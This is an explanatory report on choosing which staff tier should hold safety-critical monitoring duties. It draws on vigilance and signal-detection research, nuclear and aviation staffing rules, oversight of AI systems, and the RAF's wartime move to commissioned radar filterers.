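# Which staff should hold safety-critical monitoring duties when a lower tier is not competent

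## Monitoring duties and the ranks that hold them

Organisations that run dangerous systems assign some of their staff to watch for trouble. One airline pilot checks the other's flying, a sailor watches a radar screen, an operator monitors the pressure in a reactor, and a growing number of people watch what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do. The job usually belongs to a particular grade of staff, often a junior one, because somebody has to keep watch at every hour and in most hours nothing happens. Sometimes a test or an accident shows that this grade does the job badly, and managers have to decide whether to change the people, their training, the help they get, or the rank that holds the job.

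Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says in its guidance for employers, *Chemical Information Sheet No CHIS7*, that companies tend to examine staffing changes less carefully than equipment changes. It blames this habit for weaker defences against major accidents, some of them fatal. According to the HSE, people understand the effects of a reorganisation less well than the effects of altering the plant, and they have no generally accepted method for checking that a reorganisation is safe.

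In this report, a *tier* is a grade of staff set apart by rank, licence, education or contract. Enlisted sailors and officers are different tiers, as are operators and engineers. The *monitoring duty* is the task of watching a system or another person, recognising that something is wrong, and acting or raising the alarm. *Competence* is demonstrated ability to perform that duty to a stated standard. Employers often use a rank or degree as a proxy for competence, but it is not the same thing. *Staffing Levels and Task Organisation*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says a site needs enough "suitably qualified and experienced persons" to stay in control of its hazardous activities in all foreseeable circumstances. A senior title alone would not satisfy an inspector who applied that test.

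*Authority* is the power to make others act on one's warning, or to stop the system oneself. It does not always go with competence. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a person can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have the means to take it. They warn that a poorly designed arrangement leaves people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. The understanding and the means can belong to different people, as happened at the H. B. Robinson nuclear plant in April 1994. Every licensed operator left the area at the controls for five to ten seconds while the reactor ran at full power, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notice *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements* (1995). The shift technical advisor, an engineer without an operator's licence, noticed and told the last one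 out that he had to stay, and the operator went straight back. The advisor could spot the breach and had enough standing for the operator to listen, but was not licensed to take over the controls.

### Detecting, diagnosing and intervening

Monitoring has three steps: detecting that something has changed, diagnosing what the change means, and intervening. Brabazon and Conlin (2001) used nearly the same division in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, written when British chemical sites were cutting their operating teams and the HSE wanted a way to tell when a cut had gone too far. They judge a shift by whether it can detect an incident, diagnose it and bring the plant back to a safe state in time. They ask whether the longest time an operator might be away from the control room exceeds the shortest time in which a fault could become unrecoverable, how an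 alarm would reach him, and whether there is a back-up. In their view, a site that fails the assessment need not hire more people, since other remedies may be available.

The NRC's 2016 review of research on how control-room crews make errors uses a finer division, with five functions: noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork. Each depends on its own mental processes and can fail in its own way. According to the review, people do not work through the functions in a fixed order. An operator may act, learn something from the result and go back to revise the diagnosis.

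Suppose a computer at a chemical plant keeps a reaction vessel at 80 degrees by adjusting a cooling valve. At three in the morning, the cooling pump begins to fail. The computer opens the valve wider to compensate, so the temperature stays at 80 and no alarm sounds. The only sign of trouble is that the valve goes from 40 to 70 per cent open over an hour.

To detect the problem, the operator on watch has to look at the valve reading and know that 70 is unusual for this stage of the batch. That takes attention and familiarity with an ordinary night, and a junior operator with a year on the plant may have both. Diagnosing the cause also takes some chemistry and a good knowledge of the pipework, because it could be a worn pump, a faulty gauge or a reaction that has started to give off too much heat. If the reaction is running away, the safe action is to dump the batch at a cost of £200,000, and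 under the plant's rules only the shift manager may order that.

A manager who learns only that "the operators missed it" does not know enough to choose a remedy. An engineer might have been able to diagnose the fault in a minute but never looked at the valve. The operator might have seen the valve and guessed right, but had no permission to act. Better displays would help with detection, but not if the operator cannot interpret them, and more chemistry training would not give an operator permission to dump the batch.

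### Who keeps watch

In an airliner, the monitoring duty can pass between ranks during a single flight. One pilot flies while the other monitors, and the captain may do either. *AC 120-71B* (2017), procedural guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ties authority to the role. The monitoring pilot calls out any deviation and expects the flying pilot to correct it. If the aircraft is too high on its approach and the flying pilot does not respond to two successive calls, the airline's procedures can have the monitoring pilot take control and abandon the landing. The industry long called the monitoring pilot the "pilot not flying". According to a committee advising the FAA, the agency began to press for "pilot monitoring" in 2003 because it thought a title should describe what a pilot is doing.

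On a warship, enlisted sailors watch the radar and sonar consoles and report what they see, and a commissioned officer on watch decides what the ship will do about it. Detection is therefore mostly the job of enlisted sailors and intervention mostly that of officers, with diagnosis somewhere between the two.

Nuclear control rooms divide monitoring duties by licence. US federal regulations define a senior operator as someone licensed both to work the controls and to direct the licensed work of other operators. While a reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls. The rule does not guarantee that a senior operator is present. According to the NRC notice, the control room at the Byron plant went about 22 minutes without one in October 1993, while one reactor was at full power. The operators at their posts did not realise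 this until a colleague contacted the room and asked for the engineer in charge.

The staffing rule dates from the aftermath of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Before then, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), a senior operator could be on call as long as a licensed person was at the controls. The agency has reopened the matter for new kinds of reactor because it set its fixed numbers for large water-cooled plants and accepts that they could be too high or too low for other designs. Companies that apply under the newer Part 53 rules may propose how many licensed operators they need, in which positions and with what qualifications, if their analyses support the proposal. They must also explain how operators on shift will get engineering help in a situation that neither procedures nor training cover.

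AI companies have no officer's commission or operator's licence to determine who does the monitoring. Software flags suspicious activity, staff review some of what it flags, and engineers study how a model behaves over time. European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but Gaube and colleagues find that the roles involved remain unclear, and they list who is qualified to do the work as one of the open questions.

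### Why watching can take more skill than operating

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument against having junior staff monitor a system, even one that mostly runs itself, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She considered plants where a computer runs the process and a person stands by. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to check that the automatic system is working, and to take over or call someone more experienced when it is not. Bainbridge asks whether an unskilled person could do the checking, and finds several reasons for doubt.

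Attention fails first, because people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens (psychologists call the decline a vigilance decrement). An alarm therefore has to do the basic detecting, but somebody must still notice when the alarm is broken. People check a machine less once it has worked well for a long time (automation complacency). Managers used to make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

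In a batch process, the monitor also has to know the whole course that the process should follow, because the right temperature at two o'clock may be wrong at three. That takes special training or special displays. Checking a computer's decisions is a more serious problem. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so nobody can verify its working in real time. The monitor can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what the monitor's judgement is based on, and Bainbridge concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

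Taking over control is harder still. An experienced operator can change a setting with a few small adjustments and bring the process smoothly to its new level, whereas a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may now be little better than a beginner. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing, but someone who has been monitoring and must suddenly step in has no such preparation. Since a takeover usually happens when something has already gone wrong, the person who does it needs more skill than average.

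Referring the problem to a supervisor does not solve this lack of practice, because the supervisor will be out of practice as well. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned the process by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training the people who stand by. The HSE similarly advises hazardous sites that emergencies and other infrequent events may call for more rigorous training than daily operations do.

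Bainbridge's paper is an argument that cites a handful of studies. She did not compare what skilled and unskilled monitors missed at the same plant. She also accepts that simple pictures are enough to teach some kinds of fault-finding, provided the fault shows in a steady reading on the panel and the operator has time to wait for it. Where stopping the process is simple and cheap, she allows that the system can shut itself down without anyone taking over. Her case is strongest for systems that cannot simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight, and for faults that nobody has seen before.

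### Control and oversight

Halting a process while it runs and reviewing its records a week later are different jobs, and they may suit different tiers of staff. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) calls the first kind of work *control* and the second *oversight*. Control covers operational measures that prevent failures before or while a system runs. Oversight covers policy and governance, as well as review after the event, and mostly serves to find failures, correct them and give people reasons to avoid more. When oversight prevents harm, it does so by triggering some form of control.

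Timing does not always distinguish control from oversight. Manheim and Homewood also recognise an "active oversight", in which a person watches in real time and steps in when needed, and they accept that the label can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. An inspector at the end of an automated production line is part of the control loop if the line and the inspector count as one system, but is overseeing the machinery if they count as two. A manager choosing a tier can ask whether the person would see a fault before it did harm and could stop it, without deciding which label applies.

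Some systems cannot be monitored competently by staff of any rank. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise. Other systems run slowly enough to watch but are too hard to understand for watching to help. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an AI model that edits the code of a complex program. Even the program's developers often do not understand what a change will do, so having a person watch the edits arrive adds little, and testing the finished code is more useful.

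They also argue that a second reviewer may catch a fault missed through ordinary human error, but that further review does not help when reviewers lack the understanding to recognise that type of fault. Doubling the number of people on watch therefore helps with lapses but does little when they all lack that understanding.

Gaube and colleagues similarly divide the work into real-time, systemic and compliance layers, and their hospital example assigns each to a different profession. A radiologist corrects errors in an AI-written report on one patient. A system designer follows the tool's results over many cases and retrains it if they drift. A compliance officer, working from patients' reports, can require the retraining. Only the radiologist is in a position to catch an error before it reaches the patient, but of the three, the radiologist is probably the least able to notice a gradual decline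 in the tool's performance.

### Four responses to a tier that falls short

An organisation that finds its monitoring tier wanting has four broad responses:

- It can replace the tier and give the whole duty to a higher grade.
- It can keep the tier and add an expert to advise it, usually on diagnosis.
- It can train the tier to a higher standard and test whether the training has worked.
- It can move the duty to a lower rank, or to specialists whose main job is to watch.

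All four assume that somebody could do the job as it stands. But Bainbridge's operator has to check a computer that decides faster and on more information than any person can, so a change of staff would make no difference.

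## Telling an unqualified workforce from an unworkable task

Poor monitoring may come from a few weak individuals, from a whole tier that lacks the skill, or from a task that nobody could do well. A seeded test is the usual way to tell these causes apart. A tester plants problems without telling the monitor and counts how many the monitor reports. Airports, for example, send inspectors through checkpoints with mock weapons.

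### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The *hit rate* is the share of real problems that a monitor reports. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless events that the monitor reports as problems. A hit rate means little by itself, because anyone can reach 100 per cent by reporting everything. *Beyond detection rate*, a 2025 paper on research methods, criticises laboratory studies of attention for relying on detection rates alone, which do not show how ready a person was to respond.

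Signal detection theory separates that readiness from the ability to tell trouble from normal running. It assumes that every event gives the monitor some impression of trouble, weak or strong. Real problems give stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds of event overlap. The monitor reports whatever exceeds a personal threshold, which psychologists call the *criterion*. Someone with a low criterion reports more real problems and also more harmless events. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from a real problem and the average impression from a harmless event:

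d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve. The z of 50 per cent is 0, of 84 per cent about 1, and of 16 per cent about −1. A monitor with a d′ of zero is as likely to report a harmless event as a real one, and so cannot tell them apart.

Suppose a plant tests its operators and engineers on a mix of staged problems and harmless events. The operators report 80 per cent of the problems and raise false alarms on 10 per cent of the harmless events. The engineers report 95 per cent of the problems but raise false alarms on 32 per cent of the harmless events.

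- Operators: d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12
- Engineers: d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.32) = 1.64 + 0.47 = 2.11

The engineers are no better than the operators at recognising trouble, only readier to raise the alarm. The operators could probably match them if the manager asked for more reports of doubtful cases. Whether the manager should ask depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed problems. If 10,000 events include ten real problems, the operators will catch eight and raise about 1,000 false alarms, while the engineers will catch nine or ten and raise about 3,200. The extra false alarms are worth accepting if each leads only to a phone call and a missed problem would destroy a reactor, but not if every alarm shuts down the plant.

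### What twenty planted problems can show

Many tests of competence are too short to judge one person. Suppose a monitor takes a test with 20 planted problems and fails on the third miss. A good monitor, whose true hit rate is 95 per cent, still has about an 8 per cent chance of failing through bad luck. The test also passes about one in five poor monitors with a true hit rate of 80 per cent.

A longer test is much more accurate. With 100 planted problems and a limit of ten misses, it would wrongly fail about 1 per cent of the good monitors and pass fewer than 1 per cent of the poor ones. But if the tester keeps problems as rare as one event in a hundred, each person must monitor 10,000 events. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, point out that only about 0.3 per cent of images in cancer screening show a cancer, so measuring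 one reader reliably at that rate would take several thousand images.

### What a tier-wide failure looks like

A short test measures a tier's ability more precisely than that of any one member. If 30 operators each face 20 problems, the manager has 600 results, enough to estimate an average hit rate of 80 per cent to within about three percentage points. The spread of the scores helps the manager judge whether the trouble lies with a few people or with everyone.

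The table compares two imaginary groups of 30 operators, both with an average hit rate of 80 per cent. In the uniform group, every operator has a true hit rate of 80 per cent. In the divided group, 20 operators have a true hit rate of 95 per cent and ten have a true hit rate of 50 per cent. The table gives the expected number of operators at each score.

| Misses out of 20 | Uniform group | Divided group |
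|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 (pass) | 6 | 18 |
| 3 to 5 | 18 | 2 |
| 6 or more | 6 | 10 |

The divided group's scores form two clusters, and the manager can retrain or move the ten people who did badly. The uniform group's scores form a single cluster around four misses. The six members who pass are no better than the others, though a manager might mistake them for the talented few. On a fresh test, only one or two of those six would pass again, compared with about 17 of the 18 who passed in the divided group.

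If the scores form a single cluster, a few weak individuals are not the cause, but the tier could still be unqualified or the task unworkable. Telling these apart requires giving people from another tier the same test under the same conditions, with equally rare problems, the same length of watch and the same other duties. A rested engineer's score from 20 minutes on a quiet morning is not comparable with the score of an operator six hours into a night shift. If the engineers also catch 80 per cent of problems and raise as many false alarms, moving the duty to them will not improve the monitoring.

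The manager can also test the same operators under different conditions. If they do well in the first 15 minutes but badly in the second hour, they know what to look for, and the problem is the length of the watch. If they do badly even when they are fresh, the signal is obvious and they have nothing else to do, they probably lack the knowledge. Psychologists have measured the effects of several of these conditions since the 1940s, beginning with time on watch.

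### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were extensively trained and had every reason to concentrate, yet they missed more submarines the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the alertness of tank crews published by the US National Academies. The air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review. Accounts differ on what the air force wanted from him. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* describes his apparatus as a way to recruit suitable radar staff, while Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a study of how long a shift should last.

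Mackworth built a white dial with a six-inch pointer that moved one step every second. The pointer jumped two steps at once twelve times in 20 minutes, and the person watching had to report each double jump. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break. The results, published in 1948, showed that detection fell sharply after the first half-hour and stayed low. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the early drop at about 10 per cent, followed by a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. People who took the break recovered completely.

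Two further groups had something else to attend to during a two-hour watch. One group waited for a telephone call, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting made their detection worse overall, but their detection improved sharply when the call came. The other group also watched a second board, on which an aircraft entered a supposed danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned them to expect more signals while the aircraft was in the zone, but the warning made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, attribute the benefit of the call to the interruption, since Mackworth found that urging people to be attentive had no effect. Mackworth also found that telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline.

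Later experimenters have found the same vigilance decrement with many other tasks. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, it is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. On very demanding tasks it can begin within the first few minutes. But a complicated task does not always make the decrement worse. In several experiments by Adams and his associates, people watched 6 to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout.

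### Less able to see, or less willing to report

Psychologists agree that people report fewer signals as a watch goes on, but they have argued since 1963 about why. A tired monitor may become less sensitive, so that a real signal looks more like a harmless event. Or the monitor may be just as sensitive but, after an hour in which almost nothing happened, have raised the criterion, meaning that they need stronger evidence before they report a signal. Lower sensitivity calls for a shorter watch or a clearer signal, whereas a manager might correct a raised criterion by changing what the monitor expects.

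Klein and Feltmate trace the disagreement to two papers published that year. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people became more cautious but no less sensitive. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who used a clock hand that moved steadily and occasionally paused, found that sensitivity fell. In 1977 Swets reviewed about thirty further studies and sided mostly with Broadbent. A stricter criterion nearly always explained at least part of the decline, and when sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20 per cent.

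Parasuraman then tried to identify which tasks reduce sensitivity over time. In an experiment published in 1979, people listened to sounds that came either 15 or 30 times a minute. In one version they listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, so everything they needed was in the sound itself. In the other they listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in every condition, but sensitivity fell only when the sounds came quickly and people had to compare them from memory.

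In 1995, See and colleagues challenged that result. They pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, including many in which nobody had to remember a standard. The average effect was 0.71 standard deviations. Thomson and colleagues later objected that such results might not show a real loss of sensitivity. In many experiments, people make hardly any false alarms even at the start, so when they become more cautious, only their hits can fall. The calculated sensitivity, d′, then drops even if their actual sensitivity hasn't changed.

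To test the objection, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. Some participants occasionally saw lures, the names of animals without four legs, which caused more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to targets with responses to lures, participants still grew more cautious over time but no longer appeared to lose sensitivity. Other psychologists have disputed the study's methods and reasoning. Klein and Feltmate agree with these critics that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature. Klein and Feltmate also accept that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but think it wrong to dismiss all of them.

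Lapses of attention also complicate the measurement. Suppose a monitor who is paying attention catches 95 per cent of problems and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of harmless events, which gives a d′ of 2.9. If the monitor daydreams for a quarter of the watch and reports nothing during that time, the overall rates fall to 71 per cent and 7.5 per cent, and d′ falls to 2.0. The monitor seems to have become less sensitive and more cautious, although neither sensitivity nor caution changed while the monitor was looking. Klein and Feltmate cite a reanalysis of a large recent data set in which an apparent loss of sensitivity turned out to be lapses of this kind. A manager with the same figures should find out whether staff were looking at the screen before training them to interpret it.

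### Rare targets

A baggage screener or radiologist examines an image that stays on the screen until they decide to move on, unlike a blip that appears and vanishes, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. People still miss more targets when targets are rare. In the experiment that began this line of research, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a 2025 study.

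Most of the change seems to be in the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading theory in which searchers have two thresholds, one for how much evidence they need before calling something a target and another for how long they look before giving up. When targets are rare, they demand more evidence, so hits and false alarms both fall, and they give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that eye-movement studies confirm that people look at fewer objects in each image.

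This can mislead anyone who designs a seeded test, because planting many problems makes them common. If half the test images contain a threat, a screener who performs like the people in Wolfe's experiment has an 84 per cent chance of passing a 20-problem test that allows no more than two misses. If threats appear in one image out of a hundred, the chance is below 4 per cent. A tier can therefore pass its examination and still do badly at work, without anyone cheating or forgetting what they learned.

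Several studies that Caruso and colleagues review found that people missed more rare targets when the experimenter told them after every image whether they had been right. This is probably because hearing hundreds of times that nothing was there teaches people to expect nothing. Lyu and colleagues found this effect in both novices and experts looking for abnormal blood cells. Accurate feedback helped the people at Mackworth's clock, so whether feedback helps seems to depend on the task.

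### Automation complacency

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on automation complacency, the lax checking of a reliable machine, and on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. It found that complacency arises when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Complacency affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

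The review concludes only that experts are not immune to complacency, so they may still be less complacent than novices. But it gives a manager little reason to expect that a more senior monitor with the same other duties will start checking a reliable machine. This complacency is also hard to distinguish from a sensible use of time, because someone with three tasks, one of which is monitoring a machine that has been right a thousand times, will naturally attend to the other two.

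To test whether the problem is workload rather than knowledge, the manager takes away the monitor's other duties and plants a fault in the automatic system. If the monitor now catches it, the workload was the problem. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, compares two forms the fault can take. The machine can fail to give a warning, or it can give the wrong advice. The paper examines the first failure after a run of correct performance, which is the situation a monitor is most likely to face. An Uber test driver faced it in 2018 when her self-driving car struck a pedestrian. A monitor who has already seen the machine fail several times during a test is no longer in that situation.

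### Ability, education and seniority

Some people are much better than others at finding rare things. In a study by Schwark and colleagues, which Peltier and Becker describe, three of 40 people found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. To find out who does well, Peltier and Becker had 141 students search for a rotated T among 24 similar shapes, with a T present in only one display out of ten, and gave them short tests of memory, attention and personality. They scored search performance as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

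The best quick test was the same search with a T in half of the displays. It took 54 displays and correlated at 0.67 with the score for rare targets, so it accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation between people. Visual working memory, tested by having people remember coloured squares, correlated at 0.29 and accounted for about 8 per cent. A manager who wants good searchers would therefore do better to try candidates on a short version of the job than to look for general ability. The short version is useful for ranking people, although it overstates how many rare problems each will catch.

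The students who found rare targets most often also searched longest before deciding that a display was empty. This correlation, 0.79, was the highest in the study. Such persistence is partly a habit, and management can weaken it by rewarding screeners for the number of bags they clear per hour, which encourages them to stop looking early.

Other studies give mixed evidence on how much ability matters. *Prospective Memory, Personality, and Individual Differences* found that verbal intelligence was associated with performance on a monitoring task. The 2025 review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports conflicting evidence on whether working memory and the capacity to direct one's own attention predict how fast a person's detection declines. An able person may start the watch at a higher level and still decline as much as everyone else. The decline also occurs in other animals.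 Klein and Feltmate cite experiments that found it in rats and jumping spiders, though dolphins, which sleep with half the brain at a time, kept detecting tones for at least 120 hours.

Education and seniority have been studied less directly. The nearest evidence compares professionals with novices. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 study, notes that trained radiologists and US airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare. An earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how much rarity affected them. Expertise clearly helps people interpret what is on the screen, since a radiologist recognises tumours that a layman would not notice, but it does not seem to stop them from missing more targets when targets are rare.

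There is little evidence that clever people make worse monitors because they get bored, though managers sometimes worry about this. In Peltier and Becker's study, people with better working memory found more rare targets. Students who described themselves as more intellectual and open to experience did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.19), but that figure comes from a short personality questionnaire and is hard to interpret. The paper's summary lists introversion as a predictor, whereas its table gives the figure for "intelligence/openness to experience". *Prospective Memory, Personality, and Individual Differences* found that people who were more open to experience did better at monitoring.

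Boredom seems to affect nearly everyone. In one experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people felt more bored, strained, irritated and tired after an hour at a simulated air traffic control display than at the start. In another, reported fatigue rose by 120 per cent in 40 minutes. People rate the mental workload of watching for rare signals higher than that of mental arithmetic. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* lists stress, motivation and a tendency to mind wandering among the sources of differences between people, and none of these is specific to a particular degree or rank.

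Most of these experiments lasted minutes or a few hours, often with students who had no career at stake. They cannot show whether a graduate engineer would grow careless after a year of uneventful nights or would find another job. In Peltier and Becker's 15-minute vigilance test, the average student did slightly better at the end than at the beginning, so the test captured little decline.

### Changing the task

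Shorter watches have the best evidence. Mackworth's half-hour break restored detection completely, and much shorter pauses can help. In another early experiment, described by Klein and Feltmate, people who stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes declined much less in detection and speed than people who watched without interruption. Soldiers became slower to detect pop-up targets during three hours of simulated sentry duty, and the researchers recommended limiting such duty to an hour. Lack of sleep also reduces detection. In a simulated radar task reported in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people detected every target after six hours awake but 70 per cent after 66 hours. If an organisation cannot spare the staff for shorter watches, rotating existing staff between duties may cost less than hiring a higher grade.

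*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people also catch more signals, and hold their performance better, when the signals are louder or brighter. They do better too when a signal lasts longer, up to about four seconds, and when it reaches both the eye and the ear. In one experiment, the researchers turned up the volume halfway through a watch, and people detected more signals for the rest of the session.

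Parasuraman's work also suggests putting the normal value next to the current one so that the operator does not have to remember it. At a chemical plant, the screen could show that the cooling valve is 70 per cent open and that 40 per cent is usual at this stage of the batch. See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity even when people could compare things side by side, so this may not stop the decline over a long watch. It would still help a junior operator who does not know the usual figure.

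Detection of rare targets has been harder to improve. Peltier and Becker list seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only one increased detection. Between long stretches with rare targets and no feedback, the experimenters inserted short bursts with common targets and feedback. The benefit carried over into the stretches with rare targets, but false alarms rose too, which suggests that people had become more willing to report targets without getting better at seeing them. Schwark and colleagues got a similar result by falsely telling people, after 20 per cent of the empty displays they had judged correctly, that they had missed a target.

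Other researchers have tried incentives. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when targets carried unequal rewards than when the rewards were equal. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports, as its title indicates, some benefit from both. False feedback seems a doubtful basis for a permanent system, since staff would eventually stop believing what they were told about their performance.

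Planting problems in the everyday flow of work also makes problems more common, but without lying about the results. It lets the manager measure staff continuously under real conditions. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 study of simulated screening, found that planting problems, known as catch trials, did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. A manager who can afford only one of the two might prefer a second reader if the aim is to catch problems, and planted problems if the aim is to measure the staff.

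Automatic alarms relieve people of basic monitoring, but a good alarm can also make them complacent. One remedy is to hand the automated task back to the operator from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the benefit of doing this as well established by experiment and reproduces it in a computer simulation. Taking the task back also gives the operator regular practice at running the process by hand, a skill that Bainbridge expected to fade.

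## Replacing the lower tier with a higher one

When a tier is not competent, the most obvious response is to give its duty to a higher grade. The effect of the higher grade is hard to evaluate, because organisations tend to change recruitment, pay and training at the same time as rank. The Royal Air Force (RAF) did this in 1940 with the people who interpreted its radar reports, and the United States did it with airport screeners after the attacks of September 2001. In both cases the organisation had not yet recruited the new tier, so nobody could give both groups the same test before choosing between them.

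### Turning radar reports into tracks

At the start of the Second World War, a chain of radar stations on the British coast watched for German aircraft. The stations telephoned their readings to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters in Stanmore, near London, where plotters placed them on a map table. Neighbouring stations often reported the same aircraft in different places. A "filterer" had to decide which reports belonged together and combine them into one track, with a position, a height and a number of aircraft. Operations rooms used the tracks to direct fighters. According to *Celebrating 75 Years of Air Defence Command and Control*, an article from RAFFCA, an association of RAF fighter controllers, the raw radar reports were of little or no use until a filterer had combined them.

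The filterer's job was mostly diagnosis, one of the three steps in monitoring. The radar operators had already detected something, and other people would decide what to do about it.

The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), an official history of the scientists who worked with RAF commands, explains why the diagnosis was difficult. A station could measure an aircraft's distance to within a mile or two, but its estimate of direction was so rough that it could misplace the aircraft by as much as 20 miles. Filterers therefore relied on distances from more than one station, a method they called range-cutting.

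Suppose two stations stand 30 miles apart on a straight coast. The first reports an aircraft 50 miles away and the second reports one 40 miles away. The filterer draws an arc with a radius of 50 miles around the first station and one with a radius of 40 miles around the second. The arcs cross 40 miles straight out to sea from the second station, so the aircraft should be there. If the first station has misread the distance by a mile, the crossing point moves by less than two miles. If the filterer used only the first station's distance and direction, and the direction was wrong by 15 degrees, the plotted position would be about 13 miles from the true one.

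Range-cutting is easy with one formation in the air. With two, each station reports two distances, and the arcs can cross at four points, only two of which contain aircraft. Three formations can produce nine crossings. The filterer then needs the direction readings to rule out the false crossings, so direction errors matter more as the number of formations grows. At the end of 1939, the RAF added a second type of station to find low-flying aircraft. These stations measured direction much better, but their distance readings were erratic for many months, so a filterer had to know which type had sent each report and how far to trust it.

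Height caused the most trouble. A station estimated it by comparing the signals in two aerials at different heights, and at first this worked without ambiguity only for aircraft between about 1.5 and 6 degrees above the horizon. If we ignore the curve of the earth, an aircraft 60 miles away and below about 8,000 feet was under the lower limit. Stations should have reported only that such an aircraft was below 8,000 feet, but they quite commonly gave a definite height. They were also badly calibrated, and often disagreed about the same aircraft. The scientists at Fighter Command taught the filterers some elementary probability to help them reject bad readings. In one case, a station put a Dornier bomber at 5,000 feet. The scientist on duty weighed the contradictory reports and chose 18,000 feet, and fighters found the bomber at that height as it approached the Lincolnshire coast.

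Stations also disagreed about the number of aircraft. The scientists could offer only simple rules, such as taking the higher figure if one station counted one aircraft and another counted three.

Filterers had to do all this quickly because the aircraft kept moving. At the busiest times, one officer might have to work out and display up to 50 tracks within a minute, according to Bunker 13's *Blakelaw Filter Room*, a local-history page about one regional filter room.

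### The first filterers

Scientists invented the job of filtering. In 1937, the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt set up a group at the Bawdsey research station to work on reporting, and the group developed the filter room with the RAF, according to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*. RAFFCA's article says that filtering worked well when the scientists did it and deteriorated markedly when the RAF took over.

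The RAF gave the work to non-commissioned officers (NCOs), enlisted men such as sergeants who rank below commissioned officers. The Air Ministry's history describes them as wireless operators, but Willbond's *A Brief History of the Genesis and Evolution of the Fighter Control* describes them as senior NCOs from all trades. The difference affects how one interprets the failure, because wireless operators would have known something about radio, on which radar depends, while a group from all trades would have included men with no relevant background. Neither account mentions any test of whether the men could filter.

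The Air Ministry wrote that many of the NCOs "were not too successful", and they also lacked the prestige and authority to deal with the plotters and the staff of the radar stations. Lack of skill and lack of authority were separate problems. A filterer who did not understand height readings would make a bad track whatever his rank. But even a filterer who was right to doubt a reading might need the station to check it again, and a sergeant on the telephone was presumably easier to ignore than an officer.

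The scientists at Stanmore later became Fighter Command's operational research section, which applied scientific methods to military operations. From October 1939, they analysed almost every failure to intercept a daylight raid. The notes to *Information and the Air Defence Revolution, 1917–40* (2007) include a January 1940 paper by one of them, E. C. Williams, on the organisation and technique of the filter room. In early 1940, the scientists recommended that filterers be commissioned officers, and Fighter Command agreed after some discussion.

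Willbond dates the approval to 19 February 1940. The RAF could now recruit officers for the work, usually graduates in science or mathematics. The first 15, specially selected and trained, took up their posts on 10 June, sixteen weeks after the approval and a month before the usual starting date of the Battle of Britain.

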